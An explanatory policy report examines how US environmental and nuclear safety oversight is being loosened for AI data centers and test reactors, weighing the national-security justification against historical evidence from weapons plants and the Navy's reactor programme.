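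On July 1, the EPA (2026) announced a proposal to let states decide whether to consult the public on minor sources of air pollution. Current rules require a 30-day comment period for both minor and major sources, as former agency staff pointed out in the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Minor NSR Public Participation Requirements* (2026). Mike Koerber, a former deputy director of the EPA's air quality office, said that citizens in some states could be "kept completely in the dark". An EPA spokesperson called such criticism a false narrative and said the plan lets states choose their own process without changing emission standards. The agency expects to finish the rule in 2027, according to ABC News' *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark on data center plans* (2026).

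Notice matters because residents may have no other way to learn of a project, especially where local officials have signed non-disclosure agreements with the developer. The line between major and minor sources also gives companies a reason to keep their permitted emissions just below it. *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers* (Harder, 2026) describes a Texas permit that limits the developer VoltaGrid to 49.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, about 60 pounds below the 50-ton threshold for a major source there. Three advocacy groups have threatened to sue, alleging that companies divide or limit their projects to avoid stricter review. The EPA has long allowed companies to stay below the threshold by accepting a cap, which protects neighbours if somebody enforces it. But under the proposal, federal rules would no longer guarantee neighbours a chance to comment on the cap.

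The EPA has already changed its position on which plants the Acid Rain Program covers. The program, created in 1990, limits power plants' emissions of sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. In July the EPA (2026) issued guidance that the program doesn't cover plants with no connection to the public grid, which developers increasingly build to supply data centers. The agency reasoned that the program applies to plants that sell electricity or have to report to the Department of Energy as generating units, and that off-grid plants do neither.

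Lawyers at two environmental groups rejected this reading in Earthjustice's *Acid Rain Program and “Islanded” Power Generation Facilities* (2026). They argued that the EPA had borrowed its definition of "electric utility" from a 1990 reporting form that defines the term only for its own purposes. The acid rain rules instead take the term "generator" from that form, and the lawyers argued that it covers off-grid turbines too. The guidance's example is a gas plant of about 500 MW built to power one neighbouring data center. Natural gas contains very little sulphur, so the main loss from excluding such a plant may be emissions data, which plants in the programme generally have to collect and report.

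Harder reported that the EPA is also considering whether to treat some portable gas turbines as mobile equipment, which could make them easier to permit. Her source, John Walke of the Natural Resources Defense Council, said senior EPA officials had told his group about the plan. The agency prepared for this change in a January rule, while acknowledging concerns about air quality where many temporary turbines run in one place. A lawsuit over turbines at Elon Musk's company xAI involves the same legal question.

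Regulators already let backup generators run more in a crisis. During hot weather in 2026, the DOE issued emergency orders that allowed grid operators to make data centers run their backup generators as a last resort. The EPA does not count those hours towards the 50 hours a year that some emergency engines may run outside emergencies. People living near a site like New Carlisle could therefore breathe more exhaust during a heatwave without anyone breaking a rule.

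The EPA has finalized two broader rules that are not specific to data centers. In September the EPA (2026) repealed most of the 2024 carbon limits on power plants, including a standard for large new gas plants based on carbon capture. On December 2 the EPA (2026) completed a rule on water quality certification, which lets a state block a federally permitted project or attach conditions to it.

| Change | Status in early December 2026 | Main reasons the EPA gave |
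|---|---|---|
| Some construction before a major air permit | Proposed | Economic progress, affordable power and making the US "the AI capital of the world" |
| No federal minimum for public notice on minor sources | Proposed | "American economic development and energy dominance", and state control |
| Off-grid plants outside the Acid Rain Program | Guidance issued | "national security and economic prosperity", and protection from higher electricity bills |
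| Repeal of most 2024 carbon limits | Final | Lower costs, jobs and reliable power, with national security mentioned in passing |
| New rule on state water certification | Final | Energy, economic growth and protection of water quality |

### Loosening without a designation

None of these changes depends on a national-security designation. The EPA's spokesperson pointed out that the public-notice proposal would apply equally to laundromats and car repair shops. So the federal government can loosen oversight of data centers without giving any of them a special status, although two of the changes in the table are still proposals.

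It is less clear that commercial reasons alone were enough to get the rules relaxed. When Harder asked the White House whether its policies could increase pollution, a spokesman talked instead about economic growth and dominance over China in AI. The official who announced the acid rain guidance put national security first and prosperity second. Officials may have wanted to relax the rules anyway and used whichever reason suited the audience, much as the promoters Flyvbjerg describes did.

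The loss of federal wetlands protection is a cleaner test. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision came from a dispute over an Idaho couple's plan to build a house and did not depend on AI or defence. Yet it let dozens of data centers avoid permits that, according to Willson, were once seen as the most onerous in the process. In 2025 the EPA told its regulators to read the decision even more narrowly. For some data centers, this change in general law has removed more federal oversight than any of the EPA's unfinished proposals has so far.

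Ordinary law still gives opponents ways to respond. The EPA must take public comments before finalizing its proposals, and a coalition of nearly 200 groups has already objected to the one on public notice. Courts can strike down a final rule, and a later administration can withdraw the acid rain guidance. Neighbors can also sue a developer directly. *Islanded, But Not Unregulated or Unchallenged* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes a growing number of lawsuits against data centers over nuisance, pollution and land use.

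## The national-security justification

Lawsuits and public comments take time, and people who defend a project on national-security grounds argue that the country can't spare it. Supporters of the commercial argument can live with the usual regulators, but the security argument gives a reason to hurry or replace them:

1. A rival country is close behind, or already ahead.
2. Losing the lead would be dangerous, so even a short delay is costly.
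3. Ordinary safety and environmental reviews cause much of the delay.
4. A defence body can judge safety as well as an ordinary regulator can.
5. The government should therefore shorten the reviews or give them to a defence body.

In the United States the defence body may be the Army or the DOE, which makes the country's nuclear weapons. The argument depends mostly on premise 4. If that premise is true, the public loses little by changing the reviewer, even if the rival turns out to be years behind. Otherwise, the remaining premises show only that speed is valuable, and somebody still has to decide how much extra risk to accept for it.

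### Testing the premises

Outsiders find it hard to check how close a rival is, because governments classify the best evidence. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles and that the United States was ahead.

Claims that a rival is ahead can also be unclear about what it is ahead in. President Trump defended his 2025 push for new reactors partly by saying that "our adversaries are rapidly exporting and deploying such technology around the world". Selling more reactors abroad gives a country customers and influence, but it does not mean that its army or its AI systems are better.

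A month's delay at one data center does not set the country back a month, because companies are building many others. Haste can also cause delays. Suppose a six-month review would catch a fault that has a 5% chance of shutting a plant for two years. Skipping the review saves six months and loses an average of 1.2 months, so a planner who cared only about speed would skip it. The review would save time on average only if the chance of a shutdown were above 25%. The premise therefore holds fairly often despite this objection, but the calculation excludes injuries the fault might cause.

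The evidence that reviews cause the delay is mixed. Amazon built quickly at New Carlisle under ordinary law, and the industry's longest waits are for electricity. The evidence is stronger for nuclear power. Deseret News (2026) blamed heavy-handed regulation and permitting for 50 years of late and over-budget plants, although Flyvbjerg also found overruns in railways and tunnels, which are not subject to nuclear regulation. John Wagner of Idaho National Laboratory told the newspaper that the biggest obstacles to starting new test reactors quickly would be DOE authorisation and the supply of uranium. A faster review would remove the first obstacle but would not increase the supply of uranium.

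A defence body may have excellent engineers and know about threats that an ordinary regulator does not. But it usually wants the project finished, as the Atomic Energy Commission did when it licensed the Fermi reactor. The Department of Energy's record at its weapons plants is a reason to doubt that such a body can oversee safety well, though the US Navy's record with reactors gives some confidence that it can.

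Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf reject the whole argument in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a report for AI Now. They contend that governments are using talk of an AI arms race to weaken nuclear safety rules that took decades to build. Their criticism is strongest against premise 4. A reactor's purpose does not change how it overheats, so an urgent purpose is no evidence that a lower standard is safe.

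### Critical defense facilities

Trump gave the security claim some legal force on May 23, 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14299, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security*. He told the energy secretary to start designating AI data centers as "critical defense facilities", where appropriate, if they are on DOE sites or operate in coordination with them.

The term "defense critical electric infrastructure" comes from a 2015 amendment to the Federal Power Act, which lets the secretary of energy designate facilities that are critical to the country's defence and vulnerable if an outside supplier's electricity fails. Trump's order adds that the power plants and lines needed to run a designated data center should count as such infrastructure.

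That status matters mainly in an emergency. If the president declares that an attack or a solar storm threatens the grid, the secretary can order the owners of such equipment to keep the power on. A company that breaks an environmental rule to obey the order is not liable. If hackers disabled part of the grid and the secretary ordered a gas plant to keep supplying a designated data center, the plant could run for longer than its air permit allows, and its neighbours could not sue over the extra pollution.

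The designation does not by itself exempt a data center from county zoning or state air regulation. It also fits some new sites badly, because Congress wrote the law for facilities that depend on an outside power supplier, and many AI developers now plan to generate their own electricity.

Other parts of Executive Order 14299 change oversight more, because the DOE or the Army, rather than the NRC, would decide whether a reactor is safe. Trump told the energy secretary to use every available legal power to approve privately funded reactors on DOE land for AI and other security needs, with the goal of having the first running by November 2027. He also told the Army to operate an Army-regulated reactor at a domestic base by September 30, 2028.

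The order also sets aside at least 20 metric tons of high-assay low-enriched uranium, which is more enriched than ordinary reactor fuel and needed by many new designs. The uranium is reserved for private projects that the DOE both hosts and regulates, to power AI and other infrastructure. A company short of fuel therefore has a reason to prefer the DOE as its regulator. Officials must carry out the order to "the highest safeguards and safety and security standards", but, like most executive orders, it creates no right that a neighbour could enforce in court.

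### The July permitting order and federal land

Two months later Trump signed a broader order, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). It offers help to any "Qualifying Project", and a project has to pass only one of four tests:

- Its main backer has committed at least $500 million.
- It adds more than 100 MW of demand for electricity.
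- It protects national security.
- The secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy has selected it.

The order defines a data center project as one that needs more than 100 MW of new power for AI. Almost every project that fits the definition therefore passes the electricity test, and its backers do not need to mention national security. The security test could matter for a smaller related project, such as a factory for electrical equipment or a short transmission line.

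Qualifying projects may receive loans, grants or tax incentives, and federal officials can put them on a faster permitting schedule. These projects may also avoid some of the review required by the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), under which federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. An agency can use a categorical exclusion to skip the detailed study for a type of action that normally has no significant environmental effect. Trump asked for new exclusions for data centers and ordered agencies to presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger NEPA.

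In the same order, Trump told the EPA to change its air, water and waste rules to speed up permits, and the agency's 2026 proposals do much of what he asked. A developer with no connection to the military could benefit from all of this. The order's stated aims include "economic prosperity" and "scientific leadership" as well as national security, so it is hard to attribute much of the effect to the security claim.

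Both orders also open federal land to private developers. The Interior Department and the DOE may authorise data centers on sites they choose, and the Defense Department may competitively lease land on military bases. Trump's July order revoked Biden's order offering federal land for data centers but kept the basic idea.

Putting a project on federal land changes who can regulate it. A county usually can't apply its zoning to what the federal government builds on its own property, although it is less settled how far that protection covers a private tenant. State air rules still apply because Congress requires federal sites to follow them. Leasing the land is a federal decision, so moving a project to a military base can add a NEPA review that the same building on private land would not have needed. That helps explain why Trump wanted more exclusions from NEPA review. As landlord, the government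 could also write stricter safety conditions into the lease than a county would impose.

### The Department of Energy's reactor pilot

The change of regulator has gone furthest with small test reactors. Some of their backers hope to power AI data centers. On the day he signed the security order, Trump signed another, which the Federal Register published as *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025). He told the DOE to approve at least three reactors outside its national laboratories, with the goal that each reach a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction (criticality) by July 4, 2026.

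The 1974 law gives the NRC authority over reactors built to demonstrate that a design is suitable for commercial use. Trump declared that reactors under the DOE's control that sell no electricity would be for "research purposes" and so would fall under the DOE's authority. A few weeks later, the DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Pathway to Test Advanced Reactors* (2025) described the same programme as a "fast track to commercial licensing". A company can do research now and apply for a licence later, so the two descriptions don't strictly conflict. But a reactor tested as a step towards a commercial licence is close to what Congress meant the NRC to oversee.

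The DOE offered companies a faster process but no money. Its lawyer Seth Cohen told nuclear executives that his job was to "make sure that the government is no longer a barrier". Each company also got a "concierge team" to help its application along, and the team's members report directly to the energy secretary. A safety reviewer at the DOE might therefore feel pressure from the top of the department to finish quickly.

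### How the department rewrote its safety rules

Since 1975 the DOE has regulated its own reactors, partly through internal directives called orders. It can change these without asking for public comment, though it has usually posted them online. In the second half of 2025, officials rewrote more than a dozen of them for the pilot and shared them with the companies but not the public. The broadcaster NPR obtained copies and counted more than 750 pages cut, which left about a third of the original length (Brumfiel, 2026, *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*).

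| Subject | Earlier rule | Rewritten rule |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation doses | Keep them as low as reasonably achievable, even below the legal limit | Requirement removed |
| Critical safety systems | Assign an engineer to each one | Requirement removed |
| Water supplies | Protect them with the "best available technology" | Requirement removed |
| Radioactive discharges into sewers | Prohibited, with a few exceptions | "should be avoided" |
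| Radioactive waste | A 59-page manual | A 25-page order with parts of the manual |
| Guards and physical security | Seven directives of more than 500 pages in total | One order of 23 pages |

Page count is a crude measure of safety. About two-thirds of the pages cut came from the rules on guards and physical security, which included firearms training, emergency drills and limits on working hours. Those rules also had to cover sites that hold nuclear-weapons material, so a small test reactor may not need all of them. Still, it is odd for an administration to defend new reactors on security grounds while making its deepest cuts to the rules for guarding them. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a longstanding critic of the nuclear industry, pointed out that several of the designs use more highly enriched uranium, which could be a target for theft.

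The removal of particular duties matters more than the length of the rules. Under the old dose rule, a designer who could cheaply halve workers' exposure had to do so, even if the original exposure was legal. Without that duty, a company could use less concrete shielding or give workers longer shifts. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, told NPR that this could lower costs.

Kathryn Huff, who ran the DOE's nuclear energy office under Biden, agreed that the dose rule was worth reconsidering and that some operators had applied it too strictly. But she called the changes as a whole "very clearly a loosening" and thought the public should have debated them. Her view deserves some weight because she accepts part of the department's case.

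The cuts may not have made the work easier. Christopher Hanson, who led the NRC until Trump fired him in 2025, said the detailed rules had told contractors how to comply. Campbell worried that companies might follow the softer wording on sewers and break the Clean Water Act, which the DOE cannot rewrite.

The law required the department to publish its proposal to drop some worker safety standards for welding and breathing equipment because those standards were part of federal regulations. Officials could make the other changes quietly because the old rules were not part of those regulations. They did not need to find that publication would endanger national security.

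The DOE released the rewritten orders in February 2026, a month after NPR's report. According to *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (NPR, 2026), the department announced their publication in reply to NPR's Freedom of Information Act request. It said it had shared early copies with the companies as part of an "iterative effort". The copies NPR had seen in January were not marked as drafts and had the word "Approved" on their covers.

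### The department's defence and its critics

The DOE has said throughout that safety comes first. In a December 2025 statement carried by Michigan Public (2025), it promised "the highest standards of safety", and it later called the deleted rules unnecessary. It also argued that the reactors are safer by design and hold less radioactive material that could escape. About a dozen experts on loan from the NRC joined around 30 from the DOE to review 11 designs.

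The department used this last argument when it created a NEPA exclusion for advanced reactors in February. According to NPR's *The Trump administration exempts new nuclear reactors from environmental review* (2026), each company still has to request the exclusion. A full review would typically have required a public study of the possible effects of an accident. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that studies nuclear power, thought the exclusion was appropriate for some of the reactors and doubted that written comments on such a study would have changed any decision.

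Lyman replied that most of the designs had existed only on paper, so the department was relying on safety features that nobody had tested in a working reactor. That is a good reason to check a new design closely, but a weaker one when the test runs at very low power, because a reactor that makes almost no heat is much less likely to melt.

Four companies met the July 4 deadline: Antares Nuclear, Valar Atomics, Deployable Energy and Aalo Atomics (Washington Examiner, *Trump celebrates nuclear developers who hit ambitious July 4 deadline*, 2026). Antares was first, on June 4, with what the Department of Energy called a "zero-power" demonstration in Idaho. Valar followed on June 18 in a tentlike building in the Utah desert, where its reactor later produced tens of kilowatts of heat. Aalo followed early on July 4, also at zero power (Department of Energy, 2026).

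Huff had said that research reactors usually take at least two years to build. Nick Touran, a nuclear engineer whose company is not in the programme, said in *Red, white and glowing blue* (Brumfiel, 2026) that the country had never done anything this fast. He thought it better to build small reactors and see whether anyone would buy them than to keep talking, as the industry had for 40 years. Lyman said the department was "taking us back to the 1950s", and warned against confusing these reactors with power reactors that can make electricity safely and steadily.

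The tests showed that companies can build small reactors quickly when the DOE is in charge. They provide little evidence about the effect of deleting the safety rules, because a missing safety engineer or a thinner wall would matter most in a reactor that runs hot for years.

### How much the security claim explains

The pilot could probably have gone ahead without Executive Order 14299. The pilot's legal basis is the finding about research in the separate test-reactor order, where Trump complained mainly of "overregulated complacency" and mentioned national security in passing. The energy secretary could already change the department's internal orders. The pilot's deadline was the 250th anniversary of the Declaration of Independence, a date unrelated to any rival's timetable.

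The security claim did contribute in some places. The test-reactor order builds on the environmental exclusions that Trump requested in the security order. The military flew Valar's reactor, without its fuel, from California to Hill Air Force Base in Utah. Antares plans to put reactors on military bases in 2028, according to the Washington Examiner's *First reactor in Trump pilot program hits milestone*. Because Trump signed the two orders together, nobody can say how the pilot would have fared if he had defended it only as research. But the deleted pages are weak evidence that a security label loosens safety rules, because the officials who deleted them had another legal route and other reasons.

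### From test data to a commercial licence

The DOE's decisions may soon affect ordinary power plants. Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026) reports that the NRC finalised a rule on October 22 that lets companies reuse analyses and data from DOE and military demonstrations. Trump had asked for something like this in a third order of May 2025. He wanted the NRC to look only at the risks of a reactor's new use and not revisit risks that the DOE or the military had already addressed.

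The final text, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, is more cautious. An applicant may cite an earlier authorisation as evidence that a design's safety features work, but must show how the design satisfies the NRC's own rules and address any change in the design, site, hazards or safety assumptions.

NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the rule was "not a shortcut" and that reviews might be stricter about an accident's effects beyond the site. Lyman wanted the NRC to keep making its own decisions because he considered its procedures "far more rigorous and transparent" than those of the other departments. Even the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports the rule's aim, said in April that the new pathway had to visibly preserve the NRC's independence.

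The NRC can reasonably reuse good measurements, since they don't depend on who regulates the reactor. The danger is that it might also accept the DOE's judgement that a cooling system or a wall is good enough, even though the DOE reached that judgement under looser rules. A company that initially avoided the NRC because its reactor was for research would then get a lighter NRC review later because the research was done. The rule's wording allows the NRC to prevent this, but the first commercial applications will show whether it does.

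### Utah's Stratos project

A Utah state agency supplied the military purpose for a data center on private ranch land. Kevin O'Leary, an investor known from the television programme *Shark Tank*, wants to build the data center, called the Stratos project, in Box Elder County's Hansel Valley. Its power plants could eventually generate up to 9,000 MW, about as much as OpenAI plans to use at all seven Stargate sites combined.

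Utah's legislature created the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA) in 2007 to develop underused military land and support the state's bases. Lawmakers have since widened its role. *5 things to know about MIDA* (Knox and Cabrera, 2026) explains that the agency can levy taxes, issue bonds and decide how land is used inside its project areas, much as a city can. But its board is unelected. The governor appoints five of the seven voting members, and the leaders of the two legislative chambers appoint one each.

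| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| January | The governor's economic development office | Referred the project to MIDA |
| April 24 | MIDA's board | Created a project area of 40,000 acres |
| May 4 | Box Elder County's commissioners | Agreed to the project area |
| May 6 | The developer | Withdrew its first application for water rights |
| June | O'Leary | Agreed to halve the area |
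| June | The county's commissioners | Paused new data centers for 180 days, but exempted Stratos |
| December 2 | The county's commissioners | Banned large data centers, but left Stratos alone |

The governor's office sent the project to MIDA because it saw a military use for a very large data center. MIDA's director, Paul Morris, told the county that the authority normally turns away proposals with no military component. The Utah Governor's Office's *Frequently Asked Questions Stratos Project Area* says the under secretary of the Air Force had asked MIDA to find places for independent power and computing. It does not name a military unit that would use the site, and it says more about the benefits to the county, including 2,000 permanent jobs and up to $108 million a year in revenue.

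MIDA requires only a small military component in its projects. One of its earlier projects produced a 381-room Grand Hyatt hotel at a ski resort, where 100 rooms are available to current and retired service members at special rates. A data center that runs defence software has a stronger claim to qualify than the hotel does. But if a hotel can qualify, the test does little to distinguish projects the military needs from those it would only find useful.

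A MIDA employee emailed the county's commissioners on March 26, and the commissioners held two meetings about Stratos before the public heard of it (Carlisle, 2026, *County commissioners had two meetings about Stratos data center*). Once the plan was public, people filed nearly 4,000 formal protests against the water application, but those protests will not carry over to a new application.

Officials who had helped advance the project then disclaimed responsibility for it. In Utah Public Radio's *How Utah policy changes cleared a path for Stratos data center project*, Governor Spencer Cox says of MIDA, "I don't have control over that entity", but his office had referred the project, and governors appoint most of MIDA's voting members. Commissioner Lee Perry says the county has turned the project over to MIDA, but he and his colleagues had voted to let it proceed.

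The ordinary system might not have stopped Stratos either. Much of the county's rural land had no zoning, and the county had no rules for data centers, so Perry argued that the commissioners had little power to block the plan, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. MIDA moved its planned hotel to another county after Park City acted to preserve the land, which suggests that local opposition can matter. MIDA's involvement may also have given Box Elder's commissioners a formal vote that a private developer on unzoned land would not have needed.

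The state's environmental regulators also kept their powers. The developer still needs permits for air pollution and for any discharge into water, and the air permit has a 30-day comment period. Water rights have become a weaker check, but for a different reason. Critics say a bill from the 2026 legislative session, which covers water users in general, narrows the state engineer's power to consider the public welfare when she reviews an application.

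Politics did more than any of these bodies to shrink the project. O'Leary gave up half the area after Stuart Adams, the state senate president and a MIDA board member, wrote to him, according to Utah News Dispatch's *O'Leary Agrees to Cut Stratos Data Center Area in Half* (2026). Adams had been criticized for taking campaign donations from developers of MIDA projects, which he said did not affect his decisions. Commissioners Perry and Boyd Bingham lost their seats in the June primaries, partly over Stratos.

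By July MIDA described its work as paused, while O'Leary told The Salt Lake Tribune that his company was pressing on (*Designing the Box Elder County data center is 'full steam ahead'*). The revised plan put the buildings on about 10,000 acres and left roughly another 10,000 open. In August Cox called the approval process "not good" and asked for a bigger role for his office (The Salt Lake Tribune, *Box Elder data center process was 'not good,' Gov. Cox says*, 2026). Utah House Speaker Mike Schultz went further in November, saying that MIDA should not decide on new data centers (KSL, *A 'huge mistake'*).

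Opponents tried to put the county's decision to a public vote in November, but the county rejected their petition and they sued. Another lawsuit challenges the validity of MIDA's board. Three cases were pending when KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead* appeared in October. By then, the developer had limited the first phase to 1,500 MW, in response to comments from Cox, and promised to report its water use every year.

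KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers* reports that data centers in the unincorporated parts of the county must now use less than 10 MW of power and less than 10 acre-feet of water a year, about 3.3 million gallons. The commissioners also zoned the remaining land, so future developers must go through the planning commission first. Stratos can still go ahead under the May agreement, but O'Leary's company must get its state permits and water rights before building.

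## Evidence from nuclear weapons plants and naval reactors

The DOE's new test reactors have run for only a few months and Stratos is still a plan, so neither offers much evidence about safety over decades. There is a great deal of evidence from the plants that made America's nuclear weapons, where the agencies that needed the weapons also judged safety for more than forty years, with mostly bad results. But the US Navy's reactors had the same justification and much of the same secrecy, and their safety record is far better.

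### How the government ran its weapons plants

During the Manhattan Project, the Army owned the plants, hired private companies to run them and let nobody outside the project check their safety. The Atomic Energy Commission kept this arrangement. The network grew to about 16 major sites, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer, 2009), a Library of Congress history prepared for the board of that name. Reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, and Savannah River, in South Carolina, made plutonium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases a bomb's power. Rocky Flats, near Denver, shaped plutonium into bomb parts, and the Pantex plant in Texas assembled the weapons.

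The Atomic Energy Commission wrote safety orders into its contracts, but the companies tended to treat the orders as goals to reach eventually. The agency could in theory cancel a contract, but it relied on the same company to meet its production targets and had too few engineers to check the company's work.

After 1954, commercial reactors needed a licence, unlike the weapons plants. At first this made little difference, since the same committee of experts reviewed both kinds of reactor case by case. But a company could challenge a refusal and neighbours could demand a hearing, so the AEC needed written standards that it could defend in public, and more staff to apply them. The weapons plants faced none of this pressure. Because the AEC ran both systems in the same years, the growing gap between them is good evidence that licensing improved oversight.

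Hanford's N Reactor shows the difference. In the late 1950s the expert committee said a containment dome was "essential" to hold in radioactive material after a severe accident. The AEC built the reactor without one and opened it in 1963. The AEC later sold the reactor's steam to a power station that supplied the public grid. This made the reactor much like a commercial plant, but commercial plants had to have containment.

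### The secret release at Hanford

On the night of December 2, 1949, Hanford's operators deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine. The Three Mile Island accident released about 20 curies of it. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August, and the US Air Force wanted to practise detecting a plutonium plant from a distance.

Hanford usually let its used fuel cool for about three months before dissolving it to extract the plutonium. The iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so very little remained by then. This time the operators dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, which held roughly 600 times as much iodine as fuel cooled for 90. They also did not use the equipment that normally removed most of the iodine from the exhaust.

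Radioactive iodine settles on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid gland, especially in children. Nobody warned the farmers downwind of Hanford about the iodine release, and the public learned of it only in 1986, when the DOE opened thousands of pages of the site's records.

The security mission clearly caused this release, because a commercial owner would have had no reason to carry out such a test. But the secret test accounted for only about 1% of the iodine that Hanford put into the air, and wartime haste caused far more. Hanford released more than 700,000 curies in total, most of it in 1945, when the plant was hurrying to supply the first bombs and gave its fuel little time to cool.

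The effect on health is less certain. A federally funded study of about 3,400 people who had lived near Hanford as children found in 2002 that those with higher estimated radiation doses did not have more thyroid disease. The researchers reconstructed the doses decades later, so they could have missed a small effect, but the result is evidence against a large one.

The AEC can't easily blame ignorance for Hanford's other problem, its waste. In 1948 one of the agency's advisory panels warned that the disposal methods then in use would cause "the gravest of problems" if they continued for decades. The AEC was free to ignore its own experts, and it kept using those methods for decades.

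### The reactors that stopped in 1988

After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, Energy Secretary John Herrington asked outside scientists to examine the DOE's largest reactors. The National Academies' *Safety Issues at the Defense Production Reactors*, published in October 1987, covered the N Reactor and three reactors at Savannah River. The committee included experts on commercial and naval reactors.

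Offenhauer recounts that the committee found that the reactors did not share Chernobyl's inherent instability. But it also found that the DOE did not know how its reactors would behave in some emergencies that civilian plants had to be able to withstand, such as a loss of cooling water, and it suspected that parts at Savannah River were cracking. The committee described the management as a "loose-knit system of largely self-regulated contractors". The DOE relied almost entirely on those contractors to notice safety problems, partly because their engineers knew more than its own.

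At Savannah River, for example, the reactors ran between 1979 and 1986 at higher power than their emergency cooling could have handled in an accident. Running at higher power produced more material for weapons. The DOE began to lower the power only in late 1986, after the Academies' committee and a Senate committee had taken an interest.

The system came to a stop over the next two years. The N Reactor had shut down for safety work in January 1987, and in February 1988 Herrington put it on standby, after which it never ran again. In August 1988 operators at Savannah River kept trying to restart a reactor that was behaving in ways they did not understand, until its power surged. The DOE then kept all three of the site's working reactors shut. In October it closed a plutonium building at Rocky Flats after three people were exposed to plutonium there.

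These closures hurt the mission that had been used to excuse poor safety. Savannah River was the only American source of tritium, which the government has to keep replacing in its weapons because it decays by about 5% a year. Arms reductions prevented a shortage by allowing the DOE to recover tritium from retired bombs. Without those reductions, neglecting safety could have left the United States unable to maintain part of its arsenal.

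The timing of the reforms is also consistent with the view that a strong security claim had protected the weapons plants from scrutiny. Government auditors produced 21 reports on the plants between 1979 and 1987 and repeatedly called for more independent oversight. Congress acted only when the arms race was slowing and Herrington could remark that the country was "awash in plutonium". However, Chernobyl happened at about the same time, so the fading of the Cold War can't fully explain the reforms.

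### The raid on Rocky Flats and the cleanup bill

On June 6, 1989, more than 70 FBI and EPA agents raided Rocky Flats, a nuclear weapons plant owned by the DOE. They were looking for evidence of environmental crimes by the DOE and its contractor, Rockwell International.

The agents could do this because a federal court in Tennessee had ruled in 1984 that the ordinary law on hazardous waste applied to the DOE's plants. The department still judged its own nuclear safety, but it no longer controlled who could investigate its chemical waste. Investigators never proved the most dramatic allegation, that the plant had secretly burned waste at night, but in 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. The DOE had been paying the company millions of dollars a year in performance bonuses.

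Rocky Flats stopped making bomb parts in 1989. Its cleanup went unusually well. Contractors finished in 2005 for about $7 billion, after an earlier estimate of $37 billion. Hanford has about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, many of which have leaked, and it began turning some of the waste into glass only in October 2025. That year the Department of Energy estimated that the remaining work there would cost between $364 billion and $589 billion. The department reports more than $500 billion in cleanup liabilities across all its sites, not counting payments to sick workers.

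Better oversight would not have prevented all of this expense, because any plant that dissolves used fuel in acid makes dangerous waste, and wartime managers had little time to plan for it. But the AEC had been warned, and taxpayers have to pay for the problem that managers postponed.

### The Navy's record

Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and the DOE, designs the reactors that power American submarines and aircraft carriers. Admiral Hyman Rickover founded the programme and led it until 1982. The office sets its own safety rules and does not license its reactors through the NRC, so it is as self-regulating as Hanford was.

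The Navy reports more than 7,500 years of reactor operation without a reactor accident or a release that harmed people or the environment. Much of that record comes from the Navy itself, but the EPA has surveyed harbours that its ships use and found no significant contamination from the ships.

American civilian power reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years, and one or two of their cores have partly melted, depending on whether Fermi counts. At the same rate, the Navy could have expected between 1.5 and 3 such accidents. The chance of having none would be about 22% if the expected number were 1.5, and about 5% if it were 3. The Navy's record of having none is therefore fairly good evidence, though not proof, that its reactors are safer than civilian ones. The comparison is also imperfect because naval reactors are smaller and often run at low power.

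The weapons programme's large reactors never had a major meltdown either. The Navy's advantage over them lies more in how little radioactivity it has released and the safety margins it has kept.

Reactor safety is also only part of a crew's safety. The submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 men aboard. The usual explanation is that a seawater leak led the reactor to shut down and the crew could not restart it in time to reach the surface. The reactor released little radiation, but a procedure meant to protect it may have slowed the restart. The Navy later changed its procedures to allow a faster restart.

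### Why the Navy did better

A comparison with other military reactors rules out some simple explanations.

| Programme | Who judged its safety | People beside the reactor | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| US weapons-material reactors | The agency that needed the material | Plant workers | Large releases in the early years; the last ones closed over safety in 1988 |
| US Army small reactors | The Army and the AEC | Military crews | An explosion in Idaho killed three men in 1961 |
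| Soviet nuclear submarines | The Soviet state | Crews who lived aboard | Several fatal reactor accidents |
| US Navy reactors | Naval Reactors | Crews who live aboard | No reactor accident that harmed people or the environment |

All four had a national-security justification, and none had an independent regulator with the power to close it, so neither fact can explain why the Navy did so much better.

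Fear of radiation may make a submarine's crew careful, but it can't correct a bad design or a missing backup system. The popular explanation for naval reactor safety, that crews look after a reactor because they live beside it, applied equally to Soviet sailors. The cooling system on the Soviet submarine *K-19* still failed in July 1961, and eight men died within weeks after trying to repair it.

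Living aboard may matter mainly because a reactor failure would threaten the mission. A submarine whose reactor stops in deep water may be lost, so an officer who wants to win a war also wants a reliable reactor. By contrast, a Hanford manager could pour waste into the soil without producing any less plutonium. The people in charge took better care of whatever would interrupt their own work, as a data center's owner does.

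Strict training has more support, but its value depends on the setting. Navy operators study for months and then practise on a working reactor before they join a ship. The operators on duty at Three Mile Island in 1979 had also trained in the Navy. They cut back the emergency cooling water partly because they had learned never to let a particular tank fill up, and following that rule was a mistake in that accident. The Navy has also had lapses. In 2014 it expelled at least 34 sailors for cheating on qualification tests at a training site in South Carolina.

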